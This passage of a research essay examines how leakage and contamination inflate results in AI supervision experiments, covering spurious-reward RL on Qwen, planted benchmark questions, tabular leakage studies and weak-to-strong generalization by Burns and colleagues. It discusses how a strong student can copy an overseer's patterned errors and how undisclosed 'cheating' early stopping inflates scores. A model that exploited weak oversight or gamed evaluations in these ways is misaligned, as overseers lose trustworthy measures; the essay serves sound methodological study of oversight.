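Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how the share of findings that are true depends on the error rates of studies and on how many of the tested ideas were true. Suppose researchers test 100 new supervision methods, ten of which work, and their experiments detect a working method 80% of the time, giving eight true successes. If 5% of the 90 useless methods also appear to work, they add 4.5 false successes, and 64% of the reported successes are true. If leakage and selection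 raise the false-positive rate to 30%, the useless methods add 27 false successes, and about 23% of the reported successes are true.

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a simpler form of the calculation. After a positive result, the odds that a finding is true are the odds before the study multiplied by the study's power and divided by its false-positive rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 9, and a success multiplies them by 16 at the lower error rate and by less than 3 at the higher one. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that replication helps. By the same arithmetic, a second, independent success would raise the probability that the finding is true from 64% to 97% at the lower error rate, but only from 23% to 44% at the higher one. Both increases assume that the second team does not repeat the first team's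 leak.

The starting figure of 10% is only an illustration, but it could be realistic for new methods. Burns and colleagues list about ten ideas for improving on simple training with weak labels, and most gave negative results in early tests. A figure of 10% would be far too low for the claim that a student can outperform its supervisor at all, because they observed this in nearly every setting. If the starting figure were 50%, then 73% of successes would be true even with a false-positive rate of 30%.

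That rate is also an assumption, since nobody has measured it for supervision experiments. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many people suspect. But they similarly objected that he had chosen a model in which no study could provide strong evidence, which made his proof partly circular. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. Most supervision methods probably have some effect, so leakage may more often exaggerate a small gain than create one from nothing.

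### Whether knowledge from pretraining is leakage

Whether what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage is leakage at all is harder to decide than the cases above.

There is a good argument that a model's prior knowledge of a task is not leakage. Elicitation draws out knowledge a model already has, so a model that knew nothing about the task would be useless for testing an elicitation method. Anthropic's summary of the self-labelling method gives the example of someone with an idiosyncratic preference for poems about the sun. The method does no better than chance there because it has no way to discover the preference. The overseer of a superhuman model will also be able to draw on everything that model knows, so using this knowledge in an experiment does not count as access to the ground truth.

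Evidence also suggests that weak-to-strong generalization in language models depends on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 154 pretraining snapshots of one model and 317 of another on weak labels to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless. Students from the earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and then the gains levelled off. Students also did better when a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's activations before weak training. Yao and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a strong model without pretraining stays worse than its supervisor even if it trains on true labels. They acknowledge that other theorists have found special conditions under which pretraining isn't needed. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong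 Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved that weak supervision can draw out one pretrained skill in a small network while preserving its general capabilities.

The opposing argument is that pretraining is itself a kind of supervision. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods that make a model's answers agree with one another are unsupervised in themselves but semi-supervised as part of the full training pipeline. A similar concern arises in few-shot learning, where a model learns a new category from a handful of examples. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) treats pretraining on data from the same distribution as the test as a source of optimistic bias, and proposes ways to pretrain on other data instead. The snapshots of Yao and colleagues also fit this view. A later snapshot has a better general grasp of language, but it has also been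 trained on more human opinions about what is helpful or harmful, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Under a useful criterion from Angulo and colleagues, prior access to information is contamination only if it lets a system reach its score by some route other than the claimed capability. Memorizing the test questions and their answers is contamination, and a student that did so will do worse on new questions. But if the student learned science from textbooks and used it once the weak labels had made the task clear, it has done what the researchers claim. The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues fall somewhere in between. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, but these recorded the moves people made, while solving the puzzles requires the best move. The models had therefore seen plenty of competent chess without necessarily seeing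 the answers to the puzzles.

By this criterion, the student's 65% may accurately estimate how well it would do on new questions of the same kind, and the weak labels may explain any improvement over the zero-shot score. The result may still not extend to superhuman tasks, where the model would have to use knowledge that no human writer had ever demonstrated. So the same pretraining can be legitimate for a claim about familiar tasks but count as L3 leakage for a claim about superhuman ones.

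Burns and colleagues tried to avoid pretraining leakage by having AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label photographs for a student built on DINO, a model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. A student built on another version of DINO reached 0.58, though the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling model was only 7.1 points. This is good evidence that pretraining leakage doesn't explain the whole effect, because weak labels drew out an ability that the model had never seen anyone demonstrate. But people chose the categories and can recognise them in a photograph, so the experiment provides little evidence about distinctions that no person can make.

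## Experiments that add or remove leakage on purpose

Audits can show that a published result depends on leakage, but they can't show how much each kind of leak usually adds to a score, because published papers differ in too many other ways. Experimenters can measure this by running the same analysis twice, once correctly and once with a single deliberate error. They have done this most thoroughly with tabular data, where training a model takes little compute. There is less evidence on language models, but it includes an unusually detailed test of a claim that models can improve without accurate supervision.

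### Leaks in tabular data

Roth ran 29 experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets, most of them from the public repository OpenML. Each task had two possible answers, and the median dataset had about 1,900 rows. The correct and leaky analyses used the same random seed and the same training-test split, so the leak accounted for the difference in AUC. Roth set aside about half of the datasets for confirmation, and every effect that could be tested on them replicated.

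| Deliberate error | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling all the data before the split | 0.000 |
| Rescaling, encoding and compressing all the data before the split | −0.007 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.016 or +0.045 |
| Copying test rows into the training data (10% duplication) | +0.013 to +0.026 |
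| Memorization at the most extreme settings | over +0.07 |

The preprocessing errors that textbooks stress had almost no effect, and combining three of them slightly lowered the score. Selection and memorization had much larger effects. The two figures for random seeds come from different experiments and differ too much for either to be safely applied to other settings.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found much the same pattern in 600 pairs of clean and leaky runs, using six public datasets, two synthetic ones and three kinds of model. Rescaling all the data before the split lowered AUC by 0.0001 on average, and filling gaps with medians computed from all the data lowered it by 0.001. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 0.015, and choosing inputs using the test labels raised it by 0.019. The largest increase, 0.024, came from target encoding,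 which replaces a category such as a town with the share of yes answers among its rows.

How much a leak helps depends largely on how much information it gives about the labels of particular test rows. Rescaling subtracts a column's average, and in a dataset of 2,000 rows, each test row contributes 1/2,000 of that average and nothing about its own label. With target encoding, if a researcher computes each category's share of positive labels from all the data, a test row's own label makes up half of the encoded value when its category has only two rows. Sharma tested this with an invented categorical column unrelated to the labels. The leak added 0.059 when each category had about two rows and 0.006 when each had about 50.

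Duplicates give the model the answers, so they help more when the model can memorize individual rows. At 10% duplication, Roth found the smallest standardized effect for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and the largest for decision trees of unlimited depth. In Sharma's experiments, duplicates added 0.026 for random forests but only 0.007 for logistic regression. Other leaks can help simpler models more. Choosing inputs with the test labels added about 0.025 for logistic regression but only 0.007 for random forests, perhaps because forests can ignore useless inputs.

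Selection raises scores partly through luck and partly by finding better models. Roth compared the best configuration with one chosen at random, so the measured gain includes both effects. Roth estimated that luck made up about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size, but only about 10% at 10,000 rows, where the total gain was still 0.039 and the gain from picking a lucky seed had fallen to 0.005. These estimates assume that different seeds produce equally good models. A larger test set therefore removes most of the luck, but in a supervision experiment, choosing the best configuration would still depend on access to the ground truth.

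Textbook preprocessing errors can matter in some datasets. Choosing inputs before the split added only 0.001 in Roth's datasets with few inputs, but 0.018 in 49 datasets that had more than one input for every ten rows. Sharma's result for medians also does not show that the imputation in the 2016 civil war paper was harmless. Sharma deleted values at random and filled the gaps in each column with a single number. The civil war researchers instead estimated missing values from the rest of the data, which can carry much more information between training and test cases.

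Selection and memorization are also the leaks that supervision experiments are most exposed to, but the effect sizes above don't transfer directly, because neither Roth nor Sharma tested neural networks and gains in AUC are not equivalent to gains in accuracy. Roth does predict that neural networks trained without measures to limit overfitting would memorize at least as much as random forests.

### Test questions planted in pretraining

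In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted test questions in the training data of four small language models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3 family, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. They continued each model's pretraining on 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words), in a contaminated version with the planted questions and a clean version without them. In the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks).

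The contaminated models' scores jumped soon after the test questions appeared in their training data, but by the end of pretraining the difference from the clean models was close to zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on problems from the same benchmarks, excluding the test questions. They used either supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for its own answers. The gap reopened to more than 2 percentage points in nearly every case, and to about 4 points for the smallest model. The contaminated models had evidently retained something from the test questions that was not visible in their scores at the end of pretraining.

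These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for two models that each get about 60% right, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points around the difference. This interval doesn't include the variation between training runs. No single gap of 2 or 3 points is convincing, so the evidence comes from similar gaps appearing across models and tasks.

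After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the questions they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim treat both benchmarks as uncontaminated and take the result as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into general skill. The GSMPlus result is weak evidence for this because the benchmark consists of edited GSM8K questions, and remembering the original could help with the edited version. HumanEval is a better test, but its results come only from the larger models because the smaller ones had noisy scores on code.

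Contamination that resurfaces during training could mislead someone who compares a student with its zero-shot score. In the earlier example, the student scored 65%, the ceiling model 80% and the untrained strong model 66%, so the student recovered −0.07 of the gap. Suppose fine-tuning lets the student and the ceiling model recall enough test questions to gain 4 points each, while the zero-shot score stays at 66%. The student would then appear to have recovered 3/18, or 0.17, of it. Nobody has tested whether training on weak labels brings back leaked answers, but the experiment shows that checking for inflated scores only before training isn't enough.

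### Better scores from random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to improve a model's mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards those that match the answer key, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how much the answer key contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

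"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with different rewards and measured its score on the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote, meaning its most common answer in 64 attempts before training, raised it by 27.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any response that put something in the box meant for the final answer raised it by 13.8 points. Even rewards assigned by a coin flip raised the score by 21.4 points.

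The majority-vote result resembles unsupervised elicitation, since the labels come from the model itself. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, yet they produced nearly four-fifths of the majority-vote gain. Without that comparison, the majority-vote result would look like strong evidence that a model can supervise its own training almost as well as an answer key can. The paper's 2026 conference version recommends using spurious rewards as a control and crediting a method only with its gain beyond theirs. Majority voting gained 5.7 points more than random rewards.

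Models from other families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods, one that trains on majority-vote answers to unlabelled test questions and one that trains on a single labelled example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on other models.

### The starting score

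Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 and found that much of it depends on how one measures the untrained model. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, a fixed set of instructions and markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that has not learned to use a chat template, solved 50.6% of the problems with one and 72.2% without. Without the template, the untrained model did about as well as the model trained on random rewards.

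The table compares the scores that Shao and colleagues reported after training with each starting point.

| Reward | Score after training | Change from 49.4% | Change from 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 78.5 | +29.1 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +4.3 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5 | +24.1 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | −1.4 |
| Boxed answer | 63.2 | +13.8 | −9.0 |

Random rewards recover 74% of the gain from true answers if the baseline is 49.4%, but none of it if the baseline is 72.2%. The last column combines results from two teams, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the changes of 1 or 2 points could be noise. The 6.3-point gain from true answers is also uncertain, though it is probably more than noise.

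Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant filler text to the prompt could raise the model's score without any training. Their post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from one meaningless prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a critique of reinforcement-learning results with understated baselines. They argue that a method credited with better reasoning should at least beat prompting the original model with a few examples or asking it to reason step by step, since neither requires training.

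This criticism weakens the claim that random rewards made the model better at mathematics. It doesn't explain how random rewards could change the model in a consistent direction, or why they did so for Qwen and not for Llama.

### How noise can push a model in one direction

The explanation may be GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training algorithm both teams used. GRPO compares the answers in a group, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. However, GRPO has a clipping rule that stops a token's probability from being moved further once it is too far from its previous value. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20% in either direction.

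A token with a probability of 0.85 would have a lower limit of 0.68 and an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. If its probability falls below 0.68, the algorithm ignores updates that would lower it further but still applies those that would raise it. Increases are never blocked in this way, so the net effect is to raise the probability. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects balance. Random rewards can therefore make a model more likely to do whatever it was already very likely to do.

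Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing clipping in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable improvement in 650 training steps, although some runs still improved by chance. The original abstract left the mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation.

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping plays this role, but they think it amplifies memorized answers in Qwen. Shao and colleagues think it mainly amplifies useful reasoning habits that Qwen learned in pretraining.

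### The evidence for a habit

Shao and colleagues studied the habit of writing Python most closely. Before the reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run the code and only predicted its output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code peaked at 95.6%.

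That correlation could arise just because the model used code on easier problems, so the researchers also made it begin every answer with a sentence about solving the problem in Python. This raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Llama had never used code on these problems before, so it had no such habit to amplify.

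Shao and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, withholding rewards from any answer containing Python, and got mixed results. Rewards for boxed answers stopped helping, as the code explanation predicts, but rewards for wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500. So code can't be the only thing that training amplified. They present the code explanation as a case study, not a complete explanation, and suggest that training may also have reduced repetition in the answers.

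### The evidence for memorization

Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set from May 2025, both models scored 0%. On AIME, an annual American mathematics competition, Qwen completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

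Such exact recall is hard to explain unless the problems, or close copies of them, were in Qwen's pretraining data. A model might occasionally guess how a conventional question ends, but not for half of a benchmark, and if Qwen were good at guessing, it should have guessed well on the newer problems too.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar audit. Given partial problems, Qwen models scored 58% to 60% on MATH-500 but 0% to 3% on AIME 2025. On general-knowledge questions, included as a control, Qwen2.5-32B reproduced 23% of the missing text exactly and a much smaller Llama model reproduced 20%. This suggests that Qwen is not simply better at completing all kinds of questions.

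Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models could give the right answer after seeing only part of a problem. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4%. Llama's low score is weak evidence that it hadn't seen the problems before, because it solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same conditions. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the partial ones, so either some answers can be guessed or Llama has also seen some of these problems.

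A low completion score is poor evidence that a model is uncontaminated, although a high score can be good evidence of contamination. In the newer Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter base model completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, but the version with further training completed only 7.4%. The further training started from a model that could recite many of these problems, so it probably made the model less likely to recite them without erasing everything it had learned about them.

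These findings also raise doubt about whether the Qwen2.5 models that the planted-question experiment started from were clean, as Kocyigit and Yildirim describe them. Wu and colleagues did not test GSM8K, but if its test questions were already in Qwen's training data, five more copies would have made less difference than in a clean model, and the experiment would have underestimated the effect of leakage.

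### RandomCalculation

Evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 doesn't show that memorization caused the gains. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if mathematical strength were the cause, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program to generate such problems by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing whole numbers up to 100, as well as fractions, squares and cubes made from those numbers. The benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. For 5 steps and for 10 steps, they trained on 700 problems and tested on the other 300.

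The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model's answer is 8,500, the absolute error is far above 1 and lowers the reward by the full 0.5. The relative error is about 1% and lowers it by another 0.005, so the reward is 0.495.

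With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewarding the opposite of the correct signal quickly made the model's performance collapse. Spurious rewards produced slight gains on 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, but these gains faded on 10-step problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed accurate rewards, but even with them it never beat the best of 16 attempts by its original version.

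The experiment shows that random rewards fail to improve Qwen on at least one clean mathematical task. Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation and directly imply contamination, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than contamination. In a competition problem, the model has to choose a method, so amplifying a good habit can help. In a long arithmetic expression, the method is obvious and the hard part is calculating accurately. The habit explanation would therefore also predict little or no gain from random rewards. The accurate reward also differed, giving partial credit on RandomCalculation but only full or no credit on MATH-500.

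Wu and colleagues' supporting evidence has a similar problem. Qwen's answers before and after training with random rewards overlapped much more on MATH-500 (a score of 0.60) than on 10-step arithmetic (0.25). They interpret this as a sign that Qwen was retrieving memorized answers. But training with accurate rewards gave almost the same contrast (0.56 against 0.19), so much of the difference probably comes from the type of problem.

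Shao and colleagues found some evidence against pure memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark problems were changed so that any memorized answers would be wrong. But it stopped using code when the same problems were given a different story. The model may have learned methods tied to the wording of particular benchmarks, which would be something between a general skill and a memorized answer.

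Their own results on new competition problems support the contamination explanation somewhat more. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, rewards other than true answers changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true answers had a clear advantage. The objection to RandomCalculation doesn't apply here because these are competition problems. But each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and the two years may also differ in difficulty.

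### Attempts to separate the explanations

A better test would use problems that a model is good at but has never seen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) identified two such sets of reasoning puzzles in KOR-Bench, a benchmark built around unfamiliar rules. Qwen and Llama could both often solve these puzzles when allowed several attempts, but partial-prompt tests found no sign of contamination. Given the first 40% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for none of the puzzles in one set, compared with 8.2% of MATH-500 problems. *Mirage or Method?* argues that a model's existing proficiency at a task matters separately from contamination. Random rewards should improve both models on these puzzles if they amplify existing proficiency, but neither model if they work only with contamination.

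Other studies have looked for the cause inside the model or the algorithm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that certain layers switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But to find these layers, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better reasoning habits would also turn wrong answers into right ones, so this selection method assumes part of the conclusion.

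*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. This is consistent with the idea that noise strengthens a model's existing preferences. The paper describes its training data as uncontaminated because none of the datasets appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weaker evidence than a memorization test because the list may be incomplete, and clean training problems would not correct for a test set the model had already seen.

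*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved. It adds model strength as a third possible explanation, citing work in which clipping was too weak to carry a useful signal and random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family. The studies are hard to compare because they used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The explanations are also compatible, since a model that had seen thousands of worked solutions could easily have memorized some answers and learned useful habits from the rest.

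The random rewards supplied no knowledge, but training on them may have strengthened a good method, which would count as elicitation, or drawn out memorized answers, which would be contamination. In either case, the rise in the MATH-500 score does not show that the model learned anything from its supervision.

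## The first weak-to-strong experiments and their replication

Unlike random rewards, the labels in a weak-to-strong experiment contain some information about the right answers, mixed with errors. Burns and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in December 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million. Later studies kept the basic design, so the weaknesses that the original team disclosed still matter, even though models have improved greatly and Wen, Qiu and colleagues have automated the search for better training methods.

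### Results on three kinds of task

Most of the experiments used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions. The second task used chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The third was reward modelling for ChatGPT, in which the model predicted which of two replies a human rater had preferred.

In each case, the supervisor trained on half of the data and labelled the other half for the student. For chess, each half had 50,000 puzzles, and the test set had another 5,000. On the language tasks, the weak labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of yes.

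| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 or more when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little benefit |

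Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but often only slightly. All the reward-modelling scores lay between roughly 60% and 72%, so a PGR of 0.1 amounted to at most about one percentage point. Reward modelling is also the task closest to how developers align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

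On chess puzzles, the team raised performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students, by training through two intermediate model sizes. The small model's labels trained a somewhat larger model, which labelled fresh puzzles for the next, and so on up to the student. In preliminary tests, the same procedure helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

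### How the confidence loss works

The best language results came from the confidence loss, the extra training term that rewards a student for confident predictions. Plain training pushes the student towards the supervisor's probability on every example, including those the supervisor got wrong. The confidence loss replaces that target with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

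For each batch, the student first outputs a probability of yes for each example. The algorithm sets a threshold so that exactly half of these probabilities lie above it, and rounds those to 1 and the rest to 0. It then trains the student on a mix of these rounded answers and the weak labels. The weight on the rounded answers, α, rises steadily from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

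Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.3 chance of yes and the student gives 0.8, which is above the threshold. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more certain. Early in training, α is close to 0 and the target is near 0.3, so the student can learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions dominate the target.

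With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting PGR, about 0.5 for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor, which would make the improvement about 0.3 instead of 0.55. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues described the resulting performance as close to GPT-3.5's, and further down as between GPT-3's and GPT-3.5's.

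The threshold suits only balanced data. Burns and colleagues mention that confidence losses gave negative results when the training data were highly imbalanced or when they left out the rebalancing step. An overseer looking for rare malicious code would have highly imbalanced data. Balancing each batch is also practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes most of what an assistant writes.

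A deeper limitation is that the confidence loss reinforces the answers the student already tends to give, much as clipping does in training with random rewards. This counts as elicitation if pretraining has inclined the student towards correct answers, but it entrenches errors if the student is confidently wrong. Nobody can tell from the training data which has happened.

### Keeping the answers out

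Burns and colleagues took several precautions against leakage. Converting a multiple-choice question into yes-or-no form produces several examples, and a random split could have let the supervisor train on one and label another. Its labels would then have been more accurate than its real ability allowed, so the team kept related examples in the same half of the data. On language tasks, they chose when to stop training by checking the student against weak labels, which a real overseer could do. For chess and reward modelling, they trained for a fixed number of passes through the data.

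According to the main text, the team held out about half of the language tasks to limit the effect of repeated scoring. The appendix is more reassuring, since it says they adjusted their methods on only 8 of the 22 datasets. They also held out GPT-4, which was especially valuable because the confidence loss helped the largest students most. However, the largest students had a different maximum α from the rest, which is harder to reconcile with holding out GPT-4. The team may have extrapolated this value from smaller models, but the paper doesn't explain how they chose it.

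"Cheating" by stopping training when accuracy on the true labels peaked raised PGR by up to 0.15 on language tasks and by about 0.05 on reward modelling. The usual PGR on reward modelling is 0.1, so a researcher who did this and didn't disclose it could report a PGR about 50% higher without having improved the method.

Overfitting to the weak labels was worst when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's true accuracy then often began to fall before it had seen all the training data once, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's labels and not just memorizing individual examples. When the models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising. The confidence loss reduced the overfitting. For large gaps on language tasks, the advantage of using true labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training fell from 0.15 with plain training to about 0.05.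 Burns and colleagues note that noise may slightly inflate their peak scores.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* found that other student models also overfit to weak labels when learning mathematics. It also found that simply discarding wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so that the student does badly on hard problems. A two-stage remedy that improves both labels and questions reached a PGR of up to 1 on some models. This was the best result across three series of models and two benchmarks, so it doesn't represent the method's usual performance.

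A less obvious leak may have helped the reward models. The extra training on conversations, described earlier, included even the replies that raters liked least, so it did not directly reveal which reply raters preferred. But humans or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student could learn from better work than its supervisor could produce. Burns and colleagues compare this to pretraining leakage and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models in future.

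Combining this extra training with cheating early stopping gave a PGR of about 0.3 to 0.4 on reward modelling, which the team describes as competitive with the other two tasks. The stopping rule needs true labels, so the figure is a false positive if quoted without that caveat.

### What the strong model could do without training

Burns and colleagues also tested the models on seven of the language tasks with prompting alone. Small models did poorly, but on many tasks the largest ones, given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, rivalled models fine-tuned on true labels. With five weakly labelled examples, they matched or beat students trained with plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better.

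If five weak labels work about as well as thousands, the student learns little from most of those thousands. The labels may mainly indicate which question to answer. This fits the later finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that even random labels in a prompt can close much of the gap between zero-shot performance and performance with correct labels.

There is some evidence that training a strong model on weak labels, despite their errors, makes the correct answer easier to find inside the model. A linear probe trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model. After the model had trained on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. An overseer could not use this method directly, because the probe needs true labels.

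The chess experiments give a stronger reason for caution about baselines. Students with weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the zero-shot model. Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. These models beat the zero-shot baseline on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, which only strong players can usually solve, they did about as well as the zero-shot model or slightly worse. The average score had improved because the models got better at puzzles similar to those in training, whereas a claim about supervision beyond human ability depends on performance on the hard puzzles.

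### Errors that are easy to copy

Besides pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues name a second major difference between their experiments and the future problem, which they call imitation saliency. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing will be very good at predicting what people think. If people train it with mistaken labels, it may learn to predict their judgments, mistakes included, even where it could answer correctly. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the answers of a much smaller model, so the experiment may have made this failure unusually easy to avoid.

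The students copied their supervisors to some extent. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they shared some of their errors. But larger students shared fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of copying, because some questions are hard enough that both models would get them wrong even if each trained on true labels.

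To see what would happen if copying were easy, the team added to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could then reproduce its weak labels perfectly just by reading them. Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared, with average PGR on the language tasks falling from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

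This is an extreme test, because nobody would write the overseer's mistaken verdict into every question. But a model that is good at predicting human judgments might be able to infer the verdict without being given it, and the result would then be similar. This experiment gives more reason than any other in the paper to doubt that the main results will carry over to human overseers.

The kind of error also matters. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues started from true labels and changed some until the accuracy matched a real weak model's. They changed labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions that were easiest or hardest for the ceiling model. The labels were equally accurate in every case, but PGR varied widely. Random errors were among the easiest to overcome, since they follow no pattern that the student can learn and tend to cancel out over many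 examples.

A simpler test on science questions isolated the reason. The team gave the supervisor only some of the student's features, so that the student could copy the supervisor exactly, and the student did not substantially outperform it. When the team replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. An experimenter who simulates a weak overseer by flipping random labels will therefore find weak-to-strong generalization almost automatically. That result would be correct for random noise but misleading about people, because their mistakes follow patterns.

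### The control for pretraining leakage

In the image experiment, AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into categories. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes to predict those labels from DINO's features. They then tested the probes on 10,000 other photographs, which rules out leakage from training the probes on the test photographs.

| DINO version | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
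|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points are too large to be noise. In the 2024 conference version, Burns and colleagues say there is "guaranteed to be no pretraining leakage" in this experiment. DINO had seen neither category labels nor people doing the task, so the claim is fair for those kinds of leakage.

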